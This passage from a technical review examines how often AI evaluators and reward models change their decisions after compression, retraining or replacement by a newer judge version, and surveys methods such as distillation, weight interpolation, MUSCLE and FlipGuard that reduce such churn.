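| 500 RewardBench pairs → other RewardBench pairs | 2.29 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| RewardBench → maths comparisons | 0.59 | 3.40 | 0.33 |
| Maths comparisons → RewardBench | 1.10 | 3.40 | 1.55 |

On similar data, measured churn was clearly better than the noise model. A larger sample barely helped the noise model, which suggests that the error comes from the formula rather than a lack of data. Measured churn did badly on the other dataset because the maths comparisons had wider margins, and a single churn rate can't adjust for that. These results come from only two datasets.

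The noise model's advantage on new data is also of limited practical use, because the model needs the original evaluator's scores on the new items. A developer who has those scores can run the compressed evaluator on the same items with little extra computation and count the flips.

### Token decisions and divergence

Published studies of compressed language models often report how far the probabilities moved instead of a flip rate. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio worked out how to convert one into the other. The experiment used 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. At each position in a text, the original and the copy received the same preceding words, and a flip meant their most probable next tokens differed.

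Averaged over a text, the flip rate was close to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. At a single position, the top token may or may not change for the same total variation. If three tokens go from 50%, 40% and 10% to 44%, 46% and 10%, total variation is 6% and the top token changes. If they go from 90%, 8% and 2% to 84%, 14% and 2%, total variation is again 6% but the top token stays the same.

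A simplified case with two tokens shows why the ratio is near one. Let g be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the top token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Suppose compression shifts g by a small amount Δ, equally often in each direction, and values of g near zero are evenly spread with density ρ. A flip needs a shift towards zero that is larger than g, so

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho\,E|\Delta|}{2}$$

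where E|Δ| is the average size of the shift. The total variation at one position is about p(1 − p)|Δ|. Averaging over all values of g gives

$$\text{total variation} \approx \rho\,E|\Delta|\int_0^\infty p(1-p)\,dg = \frac{\rho\,E|\Delta|}{2}$$

The integral is ½ because p(1 − p) is the slope of p, and p rises from ½ to 1. In real text, near-ties are more common than wide gaps, which raises the ratio, but the probabilities of other tokens also change, which lowers it. The two effects roughly offset each other.

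Many reports instead give the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each position, this is the average of log(p/q) over the possible tokens, weighted by p, where p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in probabilities, and the flip rate grows roughly in proportion to the shift. The flip rate is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of KL divergence, so halving the divergence removes only about 29% of flips.

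The conversion factor also varies between models and texts. A KL divergence of 0.01 corresponded to a flip rate of 1.3% in one case and 5.7% in another. The main reason is that the conversion uses the square root of the average divergence, while the expected flip rate depends on the average of the tokens' square roots. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01, while in another a tenth of the tokens have 0.1 and the rest have none. The average divergences are equal, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first text and 0.032 in the second, which should therefore have about a third as many flips. Maths solutions resemble the second text because a model is nearly certain of most tokens in them.

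KL divergence is still reliable for comparing compressed copies of one model on one text. Almeida Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and KL divergence ranked only 0.2% of them in the wrong order. When both the model and the text differed, KL divergence misranked 10.8% of pairs and total variation misranked 1.3%.

Total variation works less well when compression does more than add small errors. When Khan and Tiwari deleted the top six of their typed decision model's 28 layers, average total variation was 44%, but fewer than 1% of decisions changed. The model became much less confident but nearly always kept the same first choice.

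A token flip rate doesn't measure damage either. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of setting weights to zero in Gemma 3 4B that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy on maths problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. The flip rate also doesn't predict how many verdicts will change when a judge writes out its reasoning, because one changed token early on can alter everything that follows.

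### Margins on unfamiliar questions

An evaluator's churn depends on the questions as well as on the compression. Khan and Tiwari tested their typed decision model on 1,221 items similar to its training data and on 800 questions from public benchmarks. They define the margin as the log-probability of the top option minus that of the second, so a margin below 1 means the top option is less than 2.7 times as likely as the second.

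| | Familiar items | Public benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before compression | 88.0% | 36.8% |
| Share with a margin below 1 | 4% | 59% |
| Churn after 4-bit compression | 4.3% | 21.4% |

The benchmark questions are an extreme test, because the model was barely better than chance on some of them. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but more than a fifth of the decisions changed. Of the 171 that changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another. A developer who measures churn only on familiar questions could badly underestimate it.

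Small margins also predict flips from causes other than compression. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used eight typed decision models as judges and added cues that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. In most of their tests, 30% of verdicts flipped when the judge had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of probability multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.48). If the chance of a flip starts at 30%, adding 0.1 to the probability lowers it to about 17%, and adding another 0.1 lowers it to about 9%.

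Two cues, however, flipped even confident verdicts: rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone and adding an invented citation to it. A large margin protects a decision from small random shifts, but an intervention that pushes scores strongly in one direction can still reverse the decision.

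## Retraining: why predictions change and how to limit it

Retraining replaces the evaluator with a new model, whereas compression adds small errors to the existing one. Some decisions change even if the developer repeats the same training procedure on the same data. Most experiments on this used image and text classifiers, many of them small by today's standards.

### Randomness in training

A neural network starts training with random weights, although in a reward model usually only the final layer is random. Training then adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, which come in random order.

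To find out which kind of randomness matters, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. They trained it five times under each condition, and average accuracy was about 92% in every condition.

| What the runs shared | Churn on CPUs | Churn on GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data order | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Starting weights | 5.7% | 5.9% |
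| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

CPU runs that shared neither had 8.0% churn, so fixing the data order alone made almost no difference. Fixing both made the CPU runs identical. But developers train large models on GPUs, which don't always add numbers in the same order, and the weights in the GPU runs diverged within 100 training steps. So a developer who fixes every random seed can still get a different evaluator.

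Accuracy is a poor guide to churn. In a larger experiment with ten runs per dataset, classifiers had 76% accuracy and 15% churn on ImageNet, which has photos in 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-100, which has small photos in 100 categories, they had 73% accuracy but 27% churn. As with compression, wrong decisions changed more often than right ones. On CIFAR-10, a second run changed 54% of wrong decisions and 2.6% of right ones.

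### Many models that fit equally well

Small random differences can change a model's predictions because the training data doesn't determine a single best model. Suppose the better answer in most preference pairs is both more accurate and more detailed. One reward model may learn to rely mainly on accuracy and another mainly on detail. They will do equally well on pairs like these, but disagree when the less detailed answer is more accurate.

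Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, summarise earlier work on conflicting predictions. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote about the set of models that fit a dataset almost equally well, now called the Rashomon set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) studied how the predictions of such models conflict, which they call predictive multiplicity. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) attribute the conflicts to training procedures that don't specify enough about the model the developer wants. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) propose training several models and withholding a decision when a statistical test can't confirm that they agree.

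Predictions can change even when both models start from the same pretrained weights. Yan and colleagues found 7.8% negative flips between two image classifiers that had started this way.

### New training data

Developers usually retrain because they have new data, and the new data is another source of churn. Prastalo and Jablonka measured this churn on nine chemistry datasets, for tasks such as predicting whether a molecule inhibits a particular enzyme. They simulated new data by randomly sampling the training set with replacement, up to its original size. Each resampled set contains about 63% of the original examples, and about 40% of the original examples appear in both of any two resampled sets.

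They trained ten small networks per dataset, each on its own sample of the training data, and compared all 45 pairs. The average difference in accuracy between two networks was 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, but churn was 8.0% to 21.8%. On the enzyme task, accuracy differed by an average of 1.8 points and churn was 16.1%.

Collecting more data may not reduce churn much. Increasing the enzyme training set from 200 to 968 molecules lowered churn only from 18.2% to 16.1%, and it was never below 14.9% at sizes in between. Churn can also differ greatly between groups, which the average doesn't show. In the dataset where 30% of molecules were positive, churn was 25.1% on the positives and 8.2% on the negatives.

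### Making training more repeatable

Averaging the outputs of several models (an ensemble) reduces the influence of any one training run. Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and the new image classifier with ensembles of 16. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 1.7% of decisions, and accuracy rose from about 70% to 74%. As they added models, negative flips kept falling after accuracy had levelled off. However, every prediction requires running 16 models.

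Ensembles did much worse in Prastalo and Jablonka's experiment when all the networks were trained on the same draw of data. Averaging five such networks changed churn by no more than 0.6 points on eight of the nine datasets. Giving each network its own draw, a method called bagging, reduced churn by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy. The two studies are compatible, because averaging removes only the kind of variation that exists among the averaged models. Yan and colleagues' two ensembles had the same training data, so their members varied in the same way as the old and new versions did. When the new version had twice as much data as the old one, ensembles of four reduced negative flips only from 4.0% to 2.8%.

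Co-distillation has a lower running cost. The developer trains two models at once and adds a penalty when their predictions differ:

$$\text{loss} = L_1 + L_2 + \beta\,[\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)]$$

L₁ and L₂ are the two models' ordinary training losses, p₁ and p₂ are their predicted probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The developer then keeps one model and discards the other, so training takes twice as much computation but prediction takes the same amount as before. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests, this lowered churn between separate training runs from 26.8% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.2% to 11.5% on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on ImageNet. Training a single model to be more confident barely changed churn.

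Prastalo and Jablonka combined the two ideas by training a pair of networks on different draws with a penalty for disagreement, then averaging their predictions. This reduced churn by a median of 65% and accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. The penalty needs careful tuning, though. The strength they chose for small networks lowered a pretrained image model's accuracy by 26 points, so they had to use a much weaker penalty for that model.

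These methods don't use the old model, so they don't deliberately preserve its errors, but they also do nothing to make the new model agree with an evaluator already in use. Prastalo and Jablonka note that low churn doesn't imply correctness, since a model that makes the same errors every time is as stable as one that is always right.

### Relabelling towards the old model

A developer who wants continuity with the current evaluator can include its predictions in the training. Cormier and colleagues did this in 2016 by changing the labels. Suppose the label y is +1 if answer A is better and −1 if answer B is better, and f(x) is the old model's score, which is positive if it prefers A. The new label is

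$$\tilde y = \begin{cases}\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)y & \text{if the old model was right}\\[4pt] \varepsilon y & \text{if the old model was wrong}\end{cases}$$

The developer sets α and ε between 0 and 1, then trains the new model to predict the new labels. With both at 0.5, a pair labelled +1 that the old model scored 0.6 gets a new label of 0.8. If the old model scored it −0.4, the new label is 0.5. That label still has the correct sign, but correcting the old model's error counts for less in training.

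Cormier and colleagues tested this with three algorithms on three datasets. Churn fell in all nine cases, by 14% to 46%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. In one case, the ratio of positive to negative flips rose from 1.35 to 1.77. This raised the chance of confirming the improvement with 100 labelled flips from 42% to 87%.

In three of the nine cases, however, that ratio fell because the method removed a larger share of the corrections than of the new errors. Relabelling can still block good changes, even though it copies the old model only where that model was right.

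They also tried preparing the first version for future updates by training a chain of 30 models, each on a random part of the data and with labels adjusted towards the previous model's predictions. They used the last model to train the version for release. This lowered churn by an average of 28%, compared with 25% for relabelling alone, a small gain for 30 extra rounds of training. The algorithms were linear models, random forests and support vector machines, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

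### Distillation from the old model

In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce another model's probabilities. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, used the old model as the teacher and mixed its probabilities with the labels. If g is the probability that the old model gave to the labelled answer, the new model's target for that answer is

$$t = \lambda + (1-\lambda)g$$

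where λ is the weight on the label. If the old model gave the labelled answer only 20%, λ = 0.5 produces a target of 60%, so the new model still learns to correct the error. With λ = 0.3 the target is 44%, and the new model learns to repeat the error. When there are only two answers, a λ of at least 0.5 prevents this on any individual item.

Jiang and colleagues prove that distillation is closely related to limiting churn. If churn is measured as the difference between the two models' probabilities, the most accurate model within the limit predicts a weighted average of the true probabilities and the old model's. Minimising the distillation loss leads to the same average.

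They tested the method by training an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on the same examples plus 1,000 more. For each method, they report the lowest churn at which the new model was at least as accurate as one trained from scratch. The table shows results for four of their datasets.

| Dataset | From scratch | Relabelling | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity prices | 18.2% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
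| Clothing photos | 18.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| House numbers | 32.1% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% |

Distillation had the lowest churn of the eight methods on all 24 datasets in the two main comparisons. It also beat co-distillation, which had 14.9% churn on the electricity data. The advantage was smaller when the old model was weak. Across tabular datasets and several network sizes, distillation won 84% of the comparisons when the old model was trained on 1,000 examples, but only 52% when it was trained on 100. These results date from 2021, and the networks were small by current standards.

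Surprisingly, copying the old model everywhere worked better than copying it only where it was right. One reason is that a label can be wrong or debatable. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and the old model correctly gives A a probability of 70%. Set both strengths in the relabelling method to 1. When the label is A, the target for A is the old model's 70%. When the label is B, the old model counts as wrong and the target for A is zero. The average target for A is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the new model gives B a slightly higher probability than A. With distillation, the average target for A is 70% for any λ.

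This bias disappears if the two strengths add up to 1. Jiang and colleagues included such settings when they tuned the relabelling method, so the bias probably isn't the only reason distillation did better. But they also gradually replaced the old model's probabilities with the true labels on items it had got wrong, and churn at equal accuracy rose steadily.

### Focal distillation and the corrections it prevents

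Yan and colleagues wanted to protect right decisions without copying wrong ones as strongly. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each training item:

$$\text{penalty}_i = \big[\alpha+\beta\cdot\mathbf 1(\text{old model right on } i)\big]\,D_i$$

D is half the squared distance between the two models' raw outputs, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for moving away from the old model is six times as large on items the old model got right as on items it got wrong.

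When Yan and colleagues trained the same ImageNet classifier twice, ordinary retraining gave a negative flip rate of 6.4%. The rate fell to 5.3% when the penalty applied only where the old model was right, to 3.9% when it applied equally everywhere, and to 2.4% with the six-to-one weighting. They think the new model has to learn the old model's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce the old model's right decisions on unfamiliar ones. With too much weight (β = 20), the negative flip rate rose to 6.9% and accuracy fell by 3 points.

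The main objection to all these methods is that keeping a new model close to the old one may also preserve the old model's errors. Yan and colleagues' published accuracies allow a test of this, because positive flips equal negative flips plus the change in accuracy.

| Update | Method | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same network | Ordinary | 6.4% | 6.4% | −0.1 points |
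| Same network | Focal | 2.4% | 2.1% | −0.2 points |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 4.9% | 9.3% | +4.4 points |
| Larger network | Focal | 2.9% | 6.6% | +3.7 points |
| Larger network, more data | Ordinary | 3.6% | 15.1% | +11.5 points |
| Larger network, more data | Focal | 2.4% | 10.2% | +7.8 points |

Focal distillation prevents corrections as well as new errors, and the net loss depends on how much better the new model would otherwise have been. In the first update, it prevented nearly equal numbers of each. In the last, it prevented about 1.1 new errors per 100 decisions but also about 4.9 corrections. That is worthwhile only if a new error does more than four times as much harm as a correction does good.

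### Interpolating old and new weights

The previous methods change the training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, instead averaged the weights of the old and new models afterwards:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

If a weight is 0.30 in the old model and 0.50 in the new one, α = 0.4 gives a combined weight of 0.42. The developer produces the new model by continuing to train the old one on the old and new data together. The developer then tries several values of α and, among those that give the desired accuracy, keeps the one with the fewest negative flips. Trying another value requires no retraining, and the final model is no slower than the original.

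Schumann and colleagues tested this on text classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. On one task, recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant, adding training data raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain from the pretrained model | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Continue from the old model | 83.2% | 2.8% |
| Continue, then interpolate | 83.4% | 1.4% |

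Interpolation treats right and wrong decisions alike, so it also reduced positive flips, from 4.9% to 3.0%. Negative flips fell by the same amount, so accuracy stayed the same. On the other two datasets, negative flips fell by more than half compared with retraining from the pretrained model, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points on one and did not fall on the other.

Averaging the weights of several new models before interpolating reduced negative flips further, to 0.7% on the voice assistant task with 16 new models. This still produces a single model, though the developer has to train all 16 first.

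Weight interpolation works only if the two models are similar enough. A model retrained from the pretrained weights ended up three times as far from the old model as one trained further from the old model's weights, and interpolating between it and the old model produced inaccurate models. Interpolation also requires both models to have the same architecture. Interpolation was less useful when the update added a new category, because the old model had never learned to recognise it. On a news dataset with three old categories and one new one, negative flips were 3.6% with interpolation and 3.5% with ordinary retraining.

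### A compatibility adapter for language models

In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues tested a method for switching to a newer language model. Developers often customise a language model by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights for one task, and they have to train a new adapter when the underlying model changes. The method, called MUSCLE, adds a second stage:

1. Train an adapter for the new language model in the ordinary way.
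2. Make a copy of it and continue training the copy on the same task.
3. At each token where the copy predicts the right next token, train it to match the new model's probabilities.
4. At each token where the copy is wrong, train it to match the old model's probabilities.

The loss for token i is therefore

$$m_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}})+(1-m_i)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}})$$

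where mᵢ is 1 if the copy is wrong and 0 if it is right. The table compares an ordinary adapter with MUSCLE on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, PIQA, the physical common sense test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Update | Test | Accuracy, ordinary → MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary → MUSCLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 → 2 | HellaSwag | 72.9% → 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
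| Llama 1 → 2 | PIQA | 74.8% → 79.3% | 11.6% → 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | HellaSwag | 78.0% → 77.9% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | GSM8K | 48.2% → 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
| Phi 1 → 1.5 | GSM8K | 30.0% → 27.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% |

The best result, a 41% reduction in negative flips on HellaSwag, is partly due to higher accuracy. The relative negative flip rate, which adjusts for this, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the copy combined knowledge from both models.

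The last row is another example of the harm in copying a weak model. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve, and MUSCLE lowered accuracy by 3 points but barely reduced negative flips. All these language models are now several generations old.

If the old model and the copy are both wrong, MUSCLE still pulls the copy towards the old model's familiar mistake, which Echterhoff and colleagues consider a benefit. They acknowledge that this could also pass on the old model's biases, but didn't test it. Negative flips on PIQA fell by 20% when the copy was trained to imitate the old model only where the old model had been right, by 26% when it was trained to imitate it everywhere, and by 34% with MUSCLE.

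The second stage requires extra training, but afterwards the developer runs only one model. The method also works only if both models divide text into the same tokens, so it can't be used for updates such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

### FlipGuard and preference training

Preference training can also make some of a policy's answers worse. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) add a penalty only when this seems to be happening. They tested it with direct preference optimization (DPO) and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

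In PPO, a reward model scores the policy's answer and an answer to the same prompt from the model before preference training. The penalty applies if the earlier model's answer scores higher by more than a small threshold ε. DPO has no separate reward model, so the penalty applies if the policy has become less likely than the earlier model to write the chosen answer y:

$$\log \pi_{0}(y\mid x)-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)>\varepsilon$$

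Here π₀ is the earlier model and π_θ is the policy. When the condition holds, FlipGuard adds −γ log π_θ(y | x) to the loss, which makes the policy more likely to write y. In PPO, y is the earlier model's better-scoring answer. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.01 or less so that the penalty wouldn't dominate training.

They tested both algorithms on four datasets, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. A negative flip here means the judge preferred the earlier model's answer. FlipGuard reduced the rate of negative flips in all eight combinations of algorithm and dataset, by 0.4 to 21.9 percentage points, and the share of answers the judge considered improved rose in seven. On the UltraFeedback dataset with DPO, negative flips fell from 24.1% to 20.6%, and improvements rose from 37.6% to 43.8%.

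FlipGuard's results depended on which model judged the answers. For DPO on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, FlipGuard increased the share of improved answers from 46.6% to 51.6% when Llama 3 was the judge, but reduced it from 50.0% to 44.1% when GPT-4 Turbo was. In PPO, the method also relies on the reward model during training, so if the reward model wrongly scores the earlier answer higher, FlipGuard preserves the worse answer.

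With Llama 3 as the judge, FlipGuard had fewer negative flips in all eight cases than a version that applied the penalty to every item. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that copying the old model on every item works better than copying it selectively. But the earlier methods selected items that the old model had got right, while FlipGuard and MUSCLE select items on which the new model is currently doing badly. That may be a better basis for selection, but of the experiments covered here, only Echterhoff and colleagues' test on PIQA compared the two on the same task.

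### Applying these methods to reward models

These experiments retrained classifiers, task-specific language models and policies, but not reward models, so they didn't measure the size of the benefit for an evaluator.

Distillation would be easy to adapt. The old reward model's margin for the chosen answer, m_old, gives a probability through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer can mix that probability with the label:

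$$t = \lambda+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-m_{\text{old}}}}$$

If the old reward model scored the rejected answer higher by a margin of 1, it gave the chosen answer a probability of 27%. With λ = 0.5, the target is 63%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.55 in favor of the chosen answer. Ordinary training uses a target of 100%, which pushes the margin much higher.

Noisy preference labels, as in the example where 70% of people preferred answer A, are a reason to copy the old reward model's probabilities on every comparison. But reward models also have systematic errors, such as favouring long answers. Distillation would pass these on to the new version, so it would be a poor choice for an update meant to remove such a bias.

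Interpolation would work for a reward model that continues training on additional preference data, but not for one built on a different language model. Ensembles are harder to justify because running 16 evaluators on every answer could take a lot of compute.

Whichever method the developer chooses, it's worth also training a new version without it. Labelling the pairs on which the two new versions disagree would show how many corrections the method prevented for each new error it avoided.

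## Replacing a judge with a newer version

Distillation and weight interpolation require access to a model's training or weights, which most developers who use a judge don't have. They write a rubric (the criteria for grading), choose a pass mark, and send each answer to another company's model. When that company releases a newer version or withdraws the old one, developers usually switch models but keep the same rubric and pass mark. This can happen several times a year. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) counts five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

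### Origin, order and resolution

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, published in October 2026, Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a formula. The judge assesses item x on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, multiplies each assessment by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a score:

$$s(x) = g\big(w_1z_1(x)+w_2z_2(x)+\dots+b\big)$$

Here the z's are the assessments, the w's are the weights, b is the offset, and g is an increasing function, so a higher total gives a higher score. A new version of the judge can differ in three ways:

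- The origin moves if only b changes. All the totals shift by the same amount.
- The order changes if the criteria gain or lose weight relative to each other. Some pairs of items then swap places.
- The judge loses resolution if g becomes nearly flat. Very different totals then produce almost the same score.

The table shows each change for five invented proposals. The old judge averages soundness and novelty.

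| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the pass mark is 6, so the old judge passes A, B and C. A new judge with a moved origin adds one point to every score, so D passes too. Subtracting one point from each new score restores all the old decisions. This kind of correction is called recalibration. The developer works it out by scoring some items with both versions.

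The judge with the changed order gives novelty three times the weight of soundness, so C overtakes B and E overtakes D. An increasing formula applied to the new scores can't undo this, because it would keep C above B. A more complicated formula wouldn't work either. A sixth proposal with 5 for soundness and 9 for novelty would get 7 from the old judge, the same as B, but the new judge would give it 8 and B 6. No formula can turn an old score of 7 into both 8 and 6.

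The judge that lost resolution computes the same totals as the old judge but rounds them all to 6. Recalibration could change the 6 to another number, but the five proposals would still be tied. A developer who monitored only the average score would notice the moved origin but miss the other two changes.

Zhang and Yang prove that, if the items are varied enough, an increasing formula can convert old scores into new ones only when every weight has been multiplied by the same positive factor. Nobody can observe the weights directly, so a developer has to infer the kind of change from the scores. Zhang and Yang propose doing this with an audit of about 200 judge calls.

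### Three version changes on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models, whose exact weights they could fix. The judges graded 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight were anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, and the other 300 formed the pool. The researchers preregistered the study by recording their prompts, hypotheses and analysis code before seeing the results of each stage.

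The table compares the versions on 220 pool proposals for Qwen and Gemma, and on all 300 for Mistral. Turnover is the share of the top 30% that is replaced, and it would be about 70% for two unrelated rankings.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, in standard deviations | 0.33 higher | 0.11 lower | 0.45 higher |
| Kendall's tau between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
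| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen's scores mainly shifted by a roughly constant amount between versions. A recalibration formula fitted to 40 random pool proposals removed about three quarters of the average difference on other proposals. But a formula fitted to 24 anchors overcorrected and left a slightly larger difference in the opposite direction. The items used for recalibration therefore need to resemble the ones the judge will grade.

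For both Qwen and Gemma, even a formula fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the differences between individual old and new scores by less than 8%. Qwen's individual differences correlated at only 0.25 between two runs, so much of their spread was noise. Gemma's correlated at 0.81, so most of its differences were real.

The new Gemma version graded the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher, so its average barely changed. Zhang and Yang treat this as a sign that the ranking changed, but a stretched scale could produce the same pattern without changing the ranking. Kendall's tau is better evidence, because it was 0.51 between versions but 0.70 and 0.82 when each version was compared with its own rerun. The new ranking may also have been better. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human soundness ratings, compared with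 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models.

The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one, giving 93% of the pool the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. When asked for a list of flaws without a score, it listed slightly more flaws in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which the old version had failed to do. The problem therefore seems to be in turning an assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made little difference. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%.

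A fourth pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, disagreed on 33% of the pool proposals about whether they deserved a 6 or higher. Recalibrating the scores with a formula fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%. Turnover in the top 30% stayed at 27%, because an increasing formula doesn't change the proposals' order.

### How much turnover a rerun would cause

The open-weight judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some proposals would have entered or left the top 30% even without a version change. Zhang and Yang graded the pool a second time with all six models to measure this disagreement between runs.

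| | Turnover, old version rerun | Turnover, new version rerun | Reported excess from the version change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 24% | 29% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma | 24% | 11% | 34.8 points |
| Mistral | 38% | 2.7% | 13.8 points |

Adding each excess to the average of the two rerun rates gives between-version turnovers of about 38%, 52% and 34%, but the headline figures are 37%, 39% and 59%. Zhang and Yang don't explain the discrepancy. Ties are a likely cause, since the rule for breaking them decides which of many equally scored proposals enter the top 30%. Calculated from the headline turnovers, the excesses would be about 11, 22 and 39 percentage points.

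By either calculation, about 70% of Qwen's turnover would have occurred in a rerun. The version change had a much larger effect on Gemma. Mistral's result is hard to interpret because so many of its scores are tied. Its new version's rerun turnover of 2.7% comes from breaking the same ties the same way both times, and doesn't mean it can reliably tell good proposals from bad ones.

### Whether newer judges are stricter

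Zhang and Yang found no general tendency for newer judges to grade more harshly, though developers sometimes assume there is one. Qwen and Mistral became more lenient. Gemma became slightly stricter on the pool, but that change could have been due to chance. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash by 0.42 on the anchors.

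The essay scores in *LLM Judges as Raters* also moved in both directions when a newer version replaced the judge. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the average score rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. It fell by 19 from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to 4, and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Recalibrating each Sonnet version against 100 human-scored essays removed the 133-point fall on average. But across the study's 12 judges, the same kind of correction reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160, because each judge also disagreed with the human scores on individual essays.

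Guo found a much stronger pattern in newer models. In November 2026, 20 models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rated each from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The share of papers rated 3 or 4 fell from 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen papers, and from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison, so the drop equals the share of papers whose decisions flipped, unlike in the compressed reward model.

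For comparison, human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews for the conference. When the models were told to accept about 30% of papers, the older Opus version still accepted 92% of a smaller set of papers, and the newer one accepted 12%.

In six of 11 comparisons between an older model and its successor, the acceptance rate fell by 25 to 71 percentage points. In the other five, it changed by no more than 12. This suggests that these companies' 2026 models tend to be stricter when they review papers. However, three of the six drops are measured from the same older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the evidence is weaker than six separate drops would be.

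Part of the change between the Opus versions was an overall shift in how high they rated papers. The models also estimated where each paper ranked among all submissions. On 57 papers, the two versions' estimates correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for reruns on a smaller set. When Guo replaced the fixed pass mark with each version's own top 30%, the two versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers instead of 32. They shared 12 of 17 selections, a turnover of 28%, and the Gemini pair had almost the same turnover. The new cutoffs did not clearly change how well either version agreed with human reviewers.

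The rating scale made the problem worse. The 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and the pass mark lay between those two grades. With so few grades in use, a modest shift in a model's assessments can reverse a large share of its decisions.

### Whether the newer model just knows more

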